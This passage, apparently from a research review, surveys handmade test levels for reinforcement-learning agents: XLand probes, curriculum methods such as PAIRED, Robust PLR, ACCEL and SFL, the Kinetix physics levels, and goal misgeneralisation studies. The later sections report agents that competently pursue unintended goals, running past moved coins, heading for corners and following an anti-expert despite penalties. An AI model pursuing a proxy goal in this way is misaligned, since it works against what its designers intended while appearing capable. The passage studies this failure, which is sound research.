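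Seeing a person succeed made no difference to AdA's performance on Spacer Tool or on Transform to Transport, where the player must turn an object into something that is safe to carry and then change it back. The team concludes that these probes may be too far from AdA's training tasks. The demonstrations rule out the possibility that AdA only needed to be shown the solution, but it remains unclear whether it failed to understand what it saw or could not reproduce the movements.

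### Access for outsiders

Neither version of the paper announces a release of XLand 2.0, the probe levels or the trained agent, and it is unclear whether anyone outside DeepMind has repeated the tests. The team published descriptions of all 58 probes and videos of some of them. An outsider could use these to build similar tasks, but not exact copies, because the descriptions leave out most of the layouts. Repeating the training would also be expensive, since the single-player agent took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips.

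The nearest substitute is *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), an open-source set of much simpler grid worlds inspired by XLand, with millions of ready-made tasks and baseline agents that can train at millions of steps per second. It is meant for the same kind of research on agents that learn during a test. But a flat grid has no cubes to nudge and no plateau to knock them off, so it could reproduce the logic of Wrong Pair Disappears much better than the physical difficulty of Small Workstation.

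DeepMind has since tested an agent in two environments that also exist outside the company, the game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. The agent had trained in neither. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent did better than its predecessor in both, and suggests that its first attempts are approaching those of a person new to such a game. Holding out a whole game is a far stricter test than holding out a combination of goal and rules. It also makes failures harder to explain, because the scenery, objects and tasks all change at once, whereas the two versions of Small Workstation differ only in whether the player can see the rules.

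## Handmade mazes, terrains and physics levels in research on training curricula

Research on training curricula uses handmade levels to compare ways of training, whereas XLand's developers used handmade probes to find out what one agent could do. The agents being compared normally share a learning algorithm and differ in how a program picks their practice levels. Some practise on random levels, others on levels that a program keeps adjusting to their progress. If the second group does better in handmade mazes, researchers take this as evidence that adaptive selection makes agents more robust. Early results on such mazes strongly favoured adaptive selection, but in some later tests the best-known adaptive methods did no better than training on random levels.

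*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name. In unsupervised environment design, people supply a world with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a "teacher" program sets those features while a "student" agent learns. The simplest teacher sets them at random, regardless of what the student can do. Researchers call this domain randomisation and use it as the baseline for adaptive methods.

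### Regret

An adaptive teacher needs a rule for which levels are worth practising. If the rule is to make the student fail, the teacher can simply wall in the goal. Dennis and colleagues proposed that the teacher should maximise regret instead:

regret(π, level) = best achievable return on the level − return of policy π on the level

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise.

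| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor that the agent always solves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maze that it solves half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solvable maze that it never solves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maze with the goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's return is the same in the last two mazes, so a teacher rewarded only for the agent's failure cannot distinguish them, but a teacher rewarded for regret can.

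This research also uses regret to define a robust agent as one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with five levels on which a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining level. Those five have a higher average score, 80, but each has a regret of 100 on the level it fails, while the first policy's regret never exceeds 25. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the first policy, the only one that succeeds on every level.

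In practice nobody knows the best achievable return on a complicated level. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they estimate regret and where they get their levels.

### PAIRED and its mazes

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the student, which they call the protagonist. Both play every level that the teacher builds, and the method estimates regret as:

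antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The teacher and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference. The teacher gets no reward for walling in the goal, because both agents then score 0. But the difference is also 0 on a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents, so the teacher gets no reward for building one of those either.

The reward for reaching the goal falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the agent uses up its time. An antagonist receives 0.91 if it needs a tenth of the time and 0.28 if it needs four-fifths. The teacher therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

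The mazes have 13 × 13 tiles inside a border. The teacher places the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks, and the agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the maze at a time. After training, the researchers tested the agents zero-shot on six kinds of maze. Two change only the number of blocks. Four Rooms has an ordinary number of blocks in an arrangement that random placement would rarely produce, but the agent can usually reach the goal by an almost straight path. The other three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, are hand-designed to require long, difficult routes.

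PAIRED had a large advantage on those three. The paper gives these success rates for two of them:

| How the teacher chose training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimising the agent's return | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage covers ten attempts by each of five separately trained agents. The 40% on Labyrinth could come from two agents that always solved it and three that never did, so the percentages alone do not show how reliably PAIRED trains a good navigator.

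Results on these mazes also don't isolate a single skill. An agent may fail Labyrinth because it forgets where it has been, explores unsystematically or has never practised in long corridors. Dennis and colleagues attribute PAIRED's success to its teacher, which built mazes where the agent's small field of view looked much as it would in a real maze. Randomly placed blocks rarely form maze-like corridors. PAIRED's advantage may therefore come less from general exploration skill than from practice in levels that resemble the test.

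The researchers chose the settings for this test using a separate set of validation mazes. They tested agents trained on regret, although the appendix reports that agents trained on the ordinary maze reward learned to solve more complex generated mazes. The settings they used for the handmade mazes may therefore not have been the best ones for generated mazes.

### Replayed levels, racing circuits and walking terrain

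PAIRED's teacher is a neural network that has to learn to build mazes, so it adapts slowly. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) instead generates levels at random, stores those on which the agent seems to have most to learn, and returns to them later. DeepMind used level replay to train the Adaptive Agent.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, made one change to PLR. In their version, Robust PLR, the agent plays each new random level only so that the program can score it, and learns only from stored levels. Training on less data sounds like a handicap, but the theory supports it. If a share p of the training uses stored levels, and training settles into an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within this distance of the optimum:

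2 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × (1 − p)

In a maze with returns between 0 and 1, a p of one half gives a distance of 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. When the agent learns only from stored levels, p is effectively 1 and the distance drops to 0. But the proof assumes that the true regret is available, and in practice the program has to use a rough estimate.

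Jiang and colleagues discuss two such estimates. Positive Value Loss (PVL) measures how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the agent's predictions with the best return it has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = average over time steps of (best return so far − predicted return)

"Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" reports that agents trained with Robust PLR transferred significantly better than those trained with ordinary PLR or PAIRED, both to mazes designed by people and, in a car-racing game, to Formula 1 circuits. The game's randomly generated tracks have few sharp turns, but the hardest of them, which Robust PLR selects, look more like circuits such as the Nürburgring.

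A good lap of the Nürburgring shows that the agent can drive a realistic course but not which ability it relied on, because the circuit was not designed to isolate a skill. One advantage of testing on existing circuits is that their shapes cannot reflect the researchers' expectations about which method will win, although the choice of circuits still can.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) added level editing with ACCEL, which makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret and stores the new versions if their estimates are also high. Many small edits can thus produce a complicated maze, even if random placement would almost never produce it in one go.

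ACCEL's developers contrast it with POET, an earlier system in which a population of programs generates terrain for a simulated two-dimensional walker. POET has to test its many agents on each new terrain, and it discards terrains using hand-set reward thresholds. ACCEL trains a single agent and needs only one desktop graphics card. Dennis and colleagues had found it hard to compare POET directly with PAIRED because much of POET is specific to the walker, so they tested a simplified version of POET in their mazes. Their physical task used a simulated hopper, and they varied its mass and the friction at test time instead of designing terrain.

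### Which levels the estimates select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual estimates find levels from which an agent can learn. They defined a level's learnability as:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is 0 when it always or never succeeds. The researchers then looked at the levels each method stored during training.

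| Method | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |

The methods mostly stored levels that the agents could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agents' predictions cause this. Suppose an agent always earns 1 in a certain maze but predicts an average return of only 0.6, because it cannot see the goal for most of the way. Its true regret is 0, but MaxMC estimates it as 0.4, so the program keeps training the agent on a maze it has mastered.

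The researchers' alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), runs the current agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability. The levels SFL chose averaged a 59% success rate and a learnability of 0.22.

A solvable maze that the agent never solves has a regret of 1 but a learnability of 0, so SFL will not select it until the agent happens to solve it. XLand's training filter had the same limitation.

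To test whether regret itself was at fault, Rutherford and colleagues also tried an oracle that used only solvable levels and scored them by the agent's failure rate. It performed as well as SFL in a robot-navigation game, on both the handmade and the sampled levels. When they applied the same rule to all levels, it did badly because it picked unsolvable ones. Regret seems to be a good guide for choosing levels when researchers can measure it, but the usual estimates of it are poor.

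### Testing each method on its own worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues object to handmade test levels because they consider the choice of levels arbitrary, so the scores do not represent general performance. They also argue that a handful of designed mazes does not test the field's claim to train agents that cope with the worst solvable levels.

Their alternative has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
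2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Find the levels on which it did worst, such as the bottom 1%.
4. Run it again on those levels and report the new success rate.

The last step matters because some levels look hard only through bad luck. If an agent had a 90% chance of success on each of 10,000 levels, the 100 levels with the worst results would show a success rate of about 58%. Running the agent again on those 100 levels would bring the rate back to about 90%.

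The researchers compared SFL with PLR, ACCEL and random levels in several worlds. In JaxNav, a navigation game they built, simulated robots find their way using distance sensors. Minigrid is the usual maze world, and XLand-MiniGrid is the open-source grid version of XLand.

| World | Handmade levels | Sampled levels |
|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | SFL ahead | SFL ahead on the worst levels, little difference on average |
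| JaxNav, several robots | SFL ahead | SFL ahead on 100 random maps |
| Minigrid | Most methods about equal | SFL ahead on the worst levels |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Not used | SFL ahead of PLR and random levels |

In JaxNav, the same method does best on both kinds of test. In Minigrid, the methods differ little on the handmade mazes, but SFL does best on the worst sampled mazes. This advantage has limited practical effect, because every method solves the vast majority of random mazes. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, the methods scored about the same even on their worst levels.

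With several robots, none of the older adaptive methods beat random levels. Unequal effort does not seem to explain SFL's lead, since Rutherford and colleagues used 60 trial runs to tune it in JaxNav, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. They also gave SFL fewer training updates in two of the worlds to offset the time it spends scoring levels.

The worst-case test is good for finding weaknesses within a generator's range, but it doesn't replace handmade levels. The worst 100 of 10,000 random mazes are still random mazes, and almost certainly none of them looks like Labyrinth. The test therefore does little to show the benefit of a teacher that builds long corridors, and it suits methods such as SFL that select levels from the same random generator.

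### Kinetix and its 74 physics levels

Michael Beukman and Jakob Foerster used handmade levels again later that year in *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a two-dimensional physics world. In every level, a green shape must touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters in the scene, which may be a car, a robot arm or a pinball machine.

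The level generator adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape. It ensures that each level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and discards levels that are solved if the agent does nothing. It does not remove impossible levels, because determining whether a physics puzzle has a solution is usually too hard. This difficulty also rules out a straightforward version of the worst-case test from *No Regrets*, which needs levels that are known to be solvable.

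Matthews and colleagues mainly measure an agent's success rate on 74 handmade levels that it does not see in training. Some levels recreate standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft or making a two-legged body walk. Others, including Pinball, Lorry and Catapult, are new. The researchers say the set tests fine motor control, navigation, planning and physical reasoning. It cannot test memory because the agent always sees the whole scene. It also cannot test whether the agent can understand an unfamiliar goal, because the goal never changes.

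Unlike XLand's gap tasks, all 74 levels are ones the generator can produce. If an agent fails one, the cause can't be a rule that excluded the situation from training, but the situation may have been so rare that the agent never encountered it.

The levels come in three sizes according to how many parts they may contain. Matthews and colleagues trained agents with SFL for 5 billion steps on random levels of each size and tested them zero-shot on the handmade levels of the same size.

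| Size | Maximum number of parts | Zero-shot result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 polygons, 2 circles, 1 joint, 1 thruster | Solved most levels |
| Medium | 6 polygons, 3 circles, 2 joints, 2 thrusters | Solved some levels |
| Large | 12 polygons, 4 circles, 6 joints, 2 thrusters | Improved slowly and unevenly |

Four of the polygons always form the floor, ceiling and walls, so a small level is very simple. The researchers think larger random levels are more often impossible, so poor training levels may partly explain the weak results on large levels.

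Agents trained with SFL beat those trained on random levels at every size. On the large handmade levels, agents trained on random levels did worse than choosing actions at random. On the medium and large sets, PLR and ACCEL, which had looked promising in mazes, were not significantly better than training on random levels.

Averaging over the handmade levels also obscures declines on individual levels. The agent's success rate tended to rise during training on most levels, but it fell on some, such as a medium level called Thrust-Control.

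### A probe with random bodies

In a separate experiment, Matthews and colleagues combined a designed task with random variation. They fixed the blue target shape at the top of the scene, out of reach, and put a movable body in the middle. The agent could do no better than move the body directly beneath the target. They varied the target's position, gave the agent 64 time steps to get there, and then measured over the next 64 whether the body's horizontal position matched the target's.

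The tests used three hand-designed bodies, Car, Snake and Thruster, and 2,000 random ones. The trained agent steered Car and Thruster very well and Snake somewhat less well. It did worse with the random bodies, but still moved them towards the target more often than chance would predict. An agent acting at random showed no such tendency.

This is better evidence of a general skill than success on any single level, because the agent could not have memorised 2,000 bodies and every target position. The weaker result on random bodies suggests that the designed ones make the agent look more general than it is. However, some random bodies may be almost impossible to steer. A comparison with agents trained specifically on each body would show how much of the shortfall is due to the agent rather than the bodies.

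### Fine-tuning and training on the handmade levels

Matthews and colleagues also took an agent trained on random medium levels, fine-tuned a separate copy on each large handmade level, and compared the copies with agents trained from scratch. Overall, the fine-tuned agents learned faster and scored higher. They became competent at difficult versions of the hopper and the walker, which the original agent could not solve zero-shot and agents trained from scratch did not solve consistently. On the Thruster-Large-Obstacles level, the earlier training slowed learning.

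In the Car-Ramp level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained on this level alone never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and did so reliably after a little fine-tuning. The initial success rate was enough to get learning started, because 100 attempts would almost always include at least one success.

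This is stronger evidence for the value of earlier training than XLand's half-hour comparison, in which the agents trained from scratch had only 100 million steps. But part of the difficulty comes from the reward the designers chose. To speed up learning, Kinetix gives the agent a small reward for moving the green shape closer to the blue one and a small penalty for moving it away, so the agent loses reward whenever it backs up. The result also comes from a single pretrained agent, and Matthews and colleagues stress that earlier training made this kind of difference on only two of the 74 levels.

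In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on all 74 handmade levels at once to compare ways of presenting the scene and controlling the motors. Lists of objects worked slightly better than images, and simple on-or-off controls worked better than continuous ones. The researchers cite these results in support of the settings they used for their main agents, which never trained on the handmade levels.

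They also trained one agent to control all seven recreated robot bodies. It controlled them all competently, but generally needed more training than an agent that specialised in one. Both experiments measure learning rather than transfer.

### Reuse and new comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using the handmade mazes after moving on from the methods they first tested. Rutherford and colleagues took their Minigrid test levels from JaxUED, a software library for curriculum research, and also credit the PAIRED paper and a second library. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses eight handmade mazes from earlier work, and its main measure is still the zero-shot success rate on them. Sharing levels makes results easier to compare, but it also means researchers keep developing new methods with the same few mazes in mind.

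One experiment in the 2026 paper adds a locked door to the mazes, so the agent has to find a key before it can reach the goal. This change takes little work and makes an old level a more specific test. An agent that solves the original maze but not the locked version probably knows how to explore and has trouble with the key, although the detour also makes the route longer.

The paper proposes a new regret estimate and compares it with MaxMC, PVL and SFL. It also tests a teacher network that, much like PAIRED's, builds the whole maze before the student enters. That teacher did substantially worse than every other method in the ordinary mazes, and the researchers left it out of the experiments with keys. In 2020, PAIRED's approach had clearly performed best on handmade mazes.

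Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the old estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, following *No Regrets*, while other researchers are trying to fix the original approach with new regret estimates. *DeepPHY* (2025) uses Kinetix's tasks for a different purpose, to test vision-language models, which take in both images and text. These models were not trained on levels from Kinetix's generator, so their results cannot show whether one training curriculum is better than another.

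Robust PLR still outperforms training on random levels in some recent tests. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) varies the task as well as the level and reports solve rates on many hand-designed problems. Their names suggest that three of these problems share a maze and differ in the object. The following results are from the version of the experiment labelled "independent".

| Object | Random levels | Robust PLR |
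|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0% | 2% |
| Red key | 6% | 62% |
| Red square | 0% | 2% |

With the key, Robust PLR has a large advantage, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With the ball or the square, the methods are practically tied because almost every attempt fails. In the "conditional" version, the advantage disappears even with the key. Training on random levels reaches 28%, while Robust PLR reaches 20% with a confidence interval of 0% to 80%.

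Every method scores zero on several of the larger mazes. These mazes may become useful when agents improve, but for now they cannot be used to rank the methods, and including them in an average makes any real difference between methods look smaller.

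## Tests that separate what an agent can do from what it pursues: CoinRun and cultural transmission

The handmade mazes in curriculum research measure whether an agent reaches the goal, but not whether it was heading for the goal or for something else in the same place. If the two are later separated, the agent may move just as skilfully but end up in the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The best-known example comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. DeepMind found another in agents it had trained to learn a route by following an expert.

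### Why new CoinRun levels could not reveal the problem

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. A program generates each level from a seed. The agent's character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles such as lava and monsters in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward.

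An agent trained on these levels could learn to get the coin or to run to the end of the level. Both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward on every level the generator makes, so testing the agent on new generated levels cannot show which goal it learned. To find out, a person has to change something that the generator always keeps fixed.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin moved to a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently on the way. The same thing happened across several training runs.

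The researchers counted it as a failure of capability when an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation when it missed the coin but reached the end. A success rate alone would have combined both kinds of failure.

When the coin is moved, an agent that runs through the whole level will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to an agent that could not see the coin. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have had a small influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible to the trained agent. Its reward barely changed, so its successes were probably accidents. *CoinRun* (2023) also reports a small edge of 3.63% for a standard agent, but suggests that the agent may just have learned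 to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with it anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level, so it seems to have been enough for training to separate the coin from the end wall, without covering every possible position.

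### Which wrong goal?

The moved-coin test shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but leaves open what it was pursuing instead. It might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or moving right for as long as it could. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using a wall that the agent could walk through.

| Test | Get the coin | Go to the end wall | Keep moving right |
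|---|---|---|---|
| New level, coin at the end | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin moved | Gets the coin | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| End wall made permeable | Depends on where the coin is | Stops at the wall | Walks through the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

The researchers also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its values. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. This is a reason to be cautious about XLand's filmed episodes, where researchers interpreted the agent's behaviour partly through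 its value estimates.

"Keep moving right" is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense, and an agent could do it out of habit. Langosco and colleagues give a formal test that compares how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule that ignores goals. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the first likelihood be higher on average and that the agent receive low reward.

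They tried the test on paths that they had constructed in a small grid:

| Path | Probability that a goal-directed agent produced it |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The test identifies the aimless path, but it gives the same value to a path that reaches the right place and one that reaches the wrong place, so only the reward distinguishes those two. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't formally specify how low the reward has to be. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so in CoinRun they relied on watching what the agent did.

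### Cheese in a corner and a yellow gem

The same study used mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The agent thus kept some of its goal of reaching the corner, even though it had met evidence in training that going there was an unreliable way to get the cheese.

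In another version, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent preferred colour in this test, but neither choice was correct, because the reward applied only to yellow lines.

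### Learning a route from an expert

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind tested whether an agent could learn from another player during a single episode and remember what it had learned after that player left. They placed agents in generated 3D worlds with obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order, which changes between episodes, and it isn't told the order. It gets a reward of +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each wrong one. The first sphere it visits always counts as correct, and it can follow the cycle in either direction.

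With n spheres, the chance of picking a correct order at random is:

2 / (n − 1)!

That is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. In training, an expert bot that follows the correct order often accompanies the agent. The bot disappears and reappears at random, so an agent that only follows it earns less than one that also remembers the route. The agent is not directly rewarded for following the bot, but an additional training signal, called an attention loss, trains its network to predict where the bot is.

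The researchers tested the agents on hand-picked probes that they had kept out of training. Some used empty worlds with four or five spheres, and others used larger worlds where the agent had to jump and find its way around obstacles. The researchers say they chose the probes to cover a wide range of worlds and games, not based on how agents performed on them. The expert in the probes was a recording of a team member who knew the right order, so the agent could not pass by relying on the training bot's habits.

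Unlike XLand's probes, these levels do not each target a different skill. The skill comes from comparing the agent's scores on the same level under three conditions: with the expert present throughout (A_full), with the expert present for the first half (A_half), and without the expert (A_solo). Dividing by the expert's own score, E, gives the measure of cultural transmission:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

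If the expert scores 1, four idealised agents would get these results:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never earns anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows but does not remember | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A score of 0 can therefore mean that the agent cannot do the task or that it can do it without help. Both happened in one training run in a small empty world. The score rose from near 0 to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. It fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experimenting.

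### What the transmission probes showed

Agents trained without an expert, without memory or without the attention loss scored zero. Those without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether. In the complex worlds, good results also depended on a curriculum that widened the range of training tasks as the agents improved.

To test recall, Bhoopchand and colleagues let the agent watch an expert for 900 steps and then continue alone for nine more 900-step periods, without resetting the world. The final agent did well for several of these periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained with an expert always present did badly as soon as the expert left. The pattern was similar whether the expert was a bot or a recorded human.

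The researchers also borrowed a test from animal studies. An expert showed the agent the correct cycle in one direction or the other. Both directions earn the same reward, so a preference for the demonstrated one must come from the demonstration. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. This is very strong evidence that information passed from the expert to the agent.

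It is less clear whether the agent memorised a path through the world or the order of the colours. Bhoopchand and colleagues say their tests do not distinguish the two, and suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping the colour order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would then go to where the spheres used to be. They also note that one team member provided all the human demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would cope with people in general.

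### An expert that goes the wrong way

In all these tests, the expert demonstrated the rewarding order, so an agent that copies whatever it sees and an agent that uses the expert to find that order would both get a transmission score near 1. Like new levels in CoinRun, the probes measured competence but could not show which of the two goals an agent was pursuing. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, lists changes in the expert's behaviour among the things the agent can handle. Such a change separates the goals only if following the expert then reduces the agent's reward.

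Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next, and ran 100 episodes in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than a player that acted at random. The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong.

The agent still found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so it had not simply broken down in an unfamiliar situation. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that gets stuck earns about 0, much more than one that follows the anti-expert, so a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

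Bhoopchand and colleagues report a related episode in which the bot demonstrated a wrong route and left, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. This rules out the idea that the agent was only staying near its partner, although the evidence is a single episode. The researchers call the result unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

The agent may not have been able to do what its designers intended. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent can do the intended task in the new situation, or could learn to with a little further training. But Bhoopchand and colleagues show an episode in which the same kind of agent cannot solve the task when no bot is present. If the agent cannot find the order alone, it may only be able to follow a bot.

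A lack of skill could be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the agent would have earned more by standing still. Trying another sphere would also have been reasonable, since after a mistake the game treats the sphere the agent has just entered as its first, and two of the other four are then correct. The agent from the small empty world that had learned to find the order by experimenting would be a better subject for the anti-expert test. If it also followed the anti-expert, a lack of skill could not be the reason.

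### Did the training reward settle the goal?

It may seem unfair to say that the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, because in every training level, running to the end earned the same reward as getting the coin. The agent therefore had no evidence of which one the designers cared about.

The usual reply is that the reward itself was clear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the goal correctly specified because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin, and that rule is still unambiguous when the coin moves. Shah and colleagues distinguish incorrect feedback from correct feedback that is compatible with several goals. The objection is therefore right about the evidence the agent received but wrong about the reward rule. Langosco and colleagues accept that, with such evidence, the result depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.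 The probe is still useful because its purpose is to find out what the agent learned, not whether the agent is to blame.

Some agents pursue the wrong goal even when their training contained evidence against it. The mouse that kept favouring the corner is one example. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalised them for being caught by monsters. Agents could also pick up shields, which protected them but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer tests after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes largely stopped favouring shields once they were useless.

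The objection holds for the yellow gem and the red line. The reward rule covers neither object, so the agent's choice shows a preference but not an error. The objection is weakest for the anti-expert, because each penalty during the test is evidence to the agent that its partner is wrong.

### How often the two goals need to come apart in training

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made a large difference, but that share is not enough in every environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of "distinguishing levels", which separate the intended goal from a substitute, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal. In a maze where the cheese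 is usually on a dish, 1% was enough.

Rare levels have little effect because they barely change the average reward. Suppose an agent always runs to the corner, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels. If finding the cheese earns 1, the agent already averages 0.99, so learning the right goal can add at most 0.01. But its regret is 1 on each level where it fails, so a curriculum that prioritises high-regret levels should train on those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises its largest regret also earns close to the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

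Their experiments mostly support this. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL, the method that edits stored levels, did so at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact regret. They could calculate the exact regret only because a program can solve such small mazes. In a more complex game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own results.

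No method can replay a level that never occurs, so when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Someone still had to allow the cheese to be placed outside the corner, either in the generator or in the rules for editing levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also improved on the original moved-cheese test by making 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, changing only the position of the cheese. The resulting map shows where an agent finds the cheese. Better training methods increased the number of cheese positions the agent reached, so an agent can learn the intended goal in part of a maze and still fail elsewhere.

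*CoinRun* describes a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning on the moved-coin levels without reward. It reports that this agent learned the right goal, but those levels were no longer held out. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. In its case study, the goal is always in the top right corner during training. Before running any test, a reader might notice that a tree ignores the goal's position. But the test levels move both the goal and the lava that the agent must avoid, so a low score alone would not show which change caused it.

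### Testing 276 pairs of objects

Moving the coin in CoinRun tests one pair of rival goals, and somebody has to think of that pair first. Brown and Young (2026) compared goals systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in generated mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

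The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between these objects in training. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a single score per agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the yellow gem test had suggested. The result depends on the particular shapes and colours, so one pair of objects is weak evidence about agents in general.

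Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after learning to pursue a different one, and reversing the order of the two targets could significantly change their final preferences. Two agents can therefore both be good at reaching the latest target and still choose differently when it is absent. Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, and it worked for kinds of training that they had not used to fit it.

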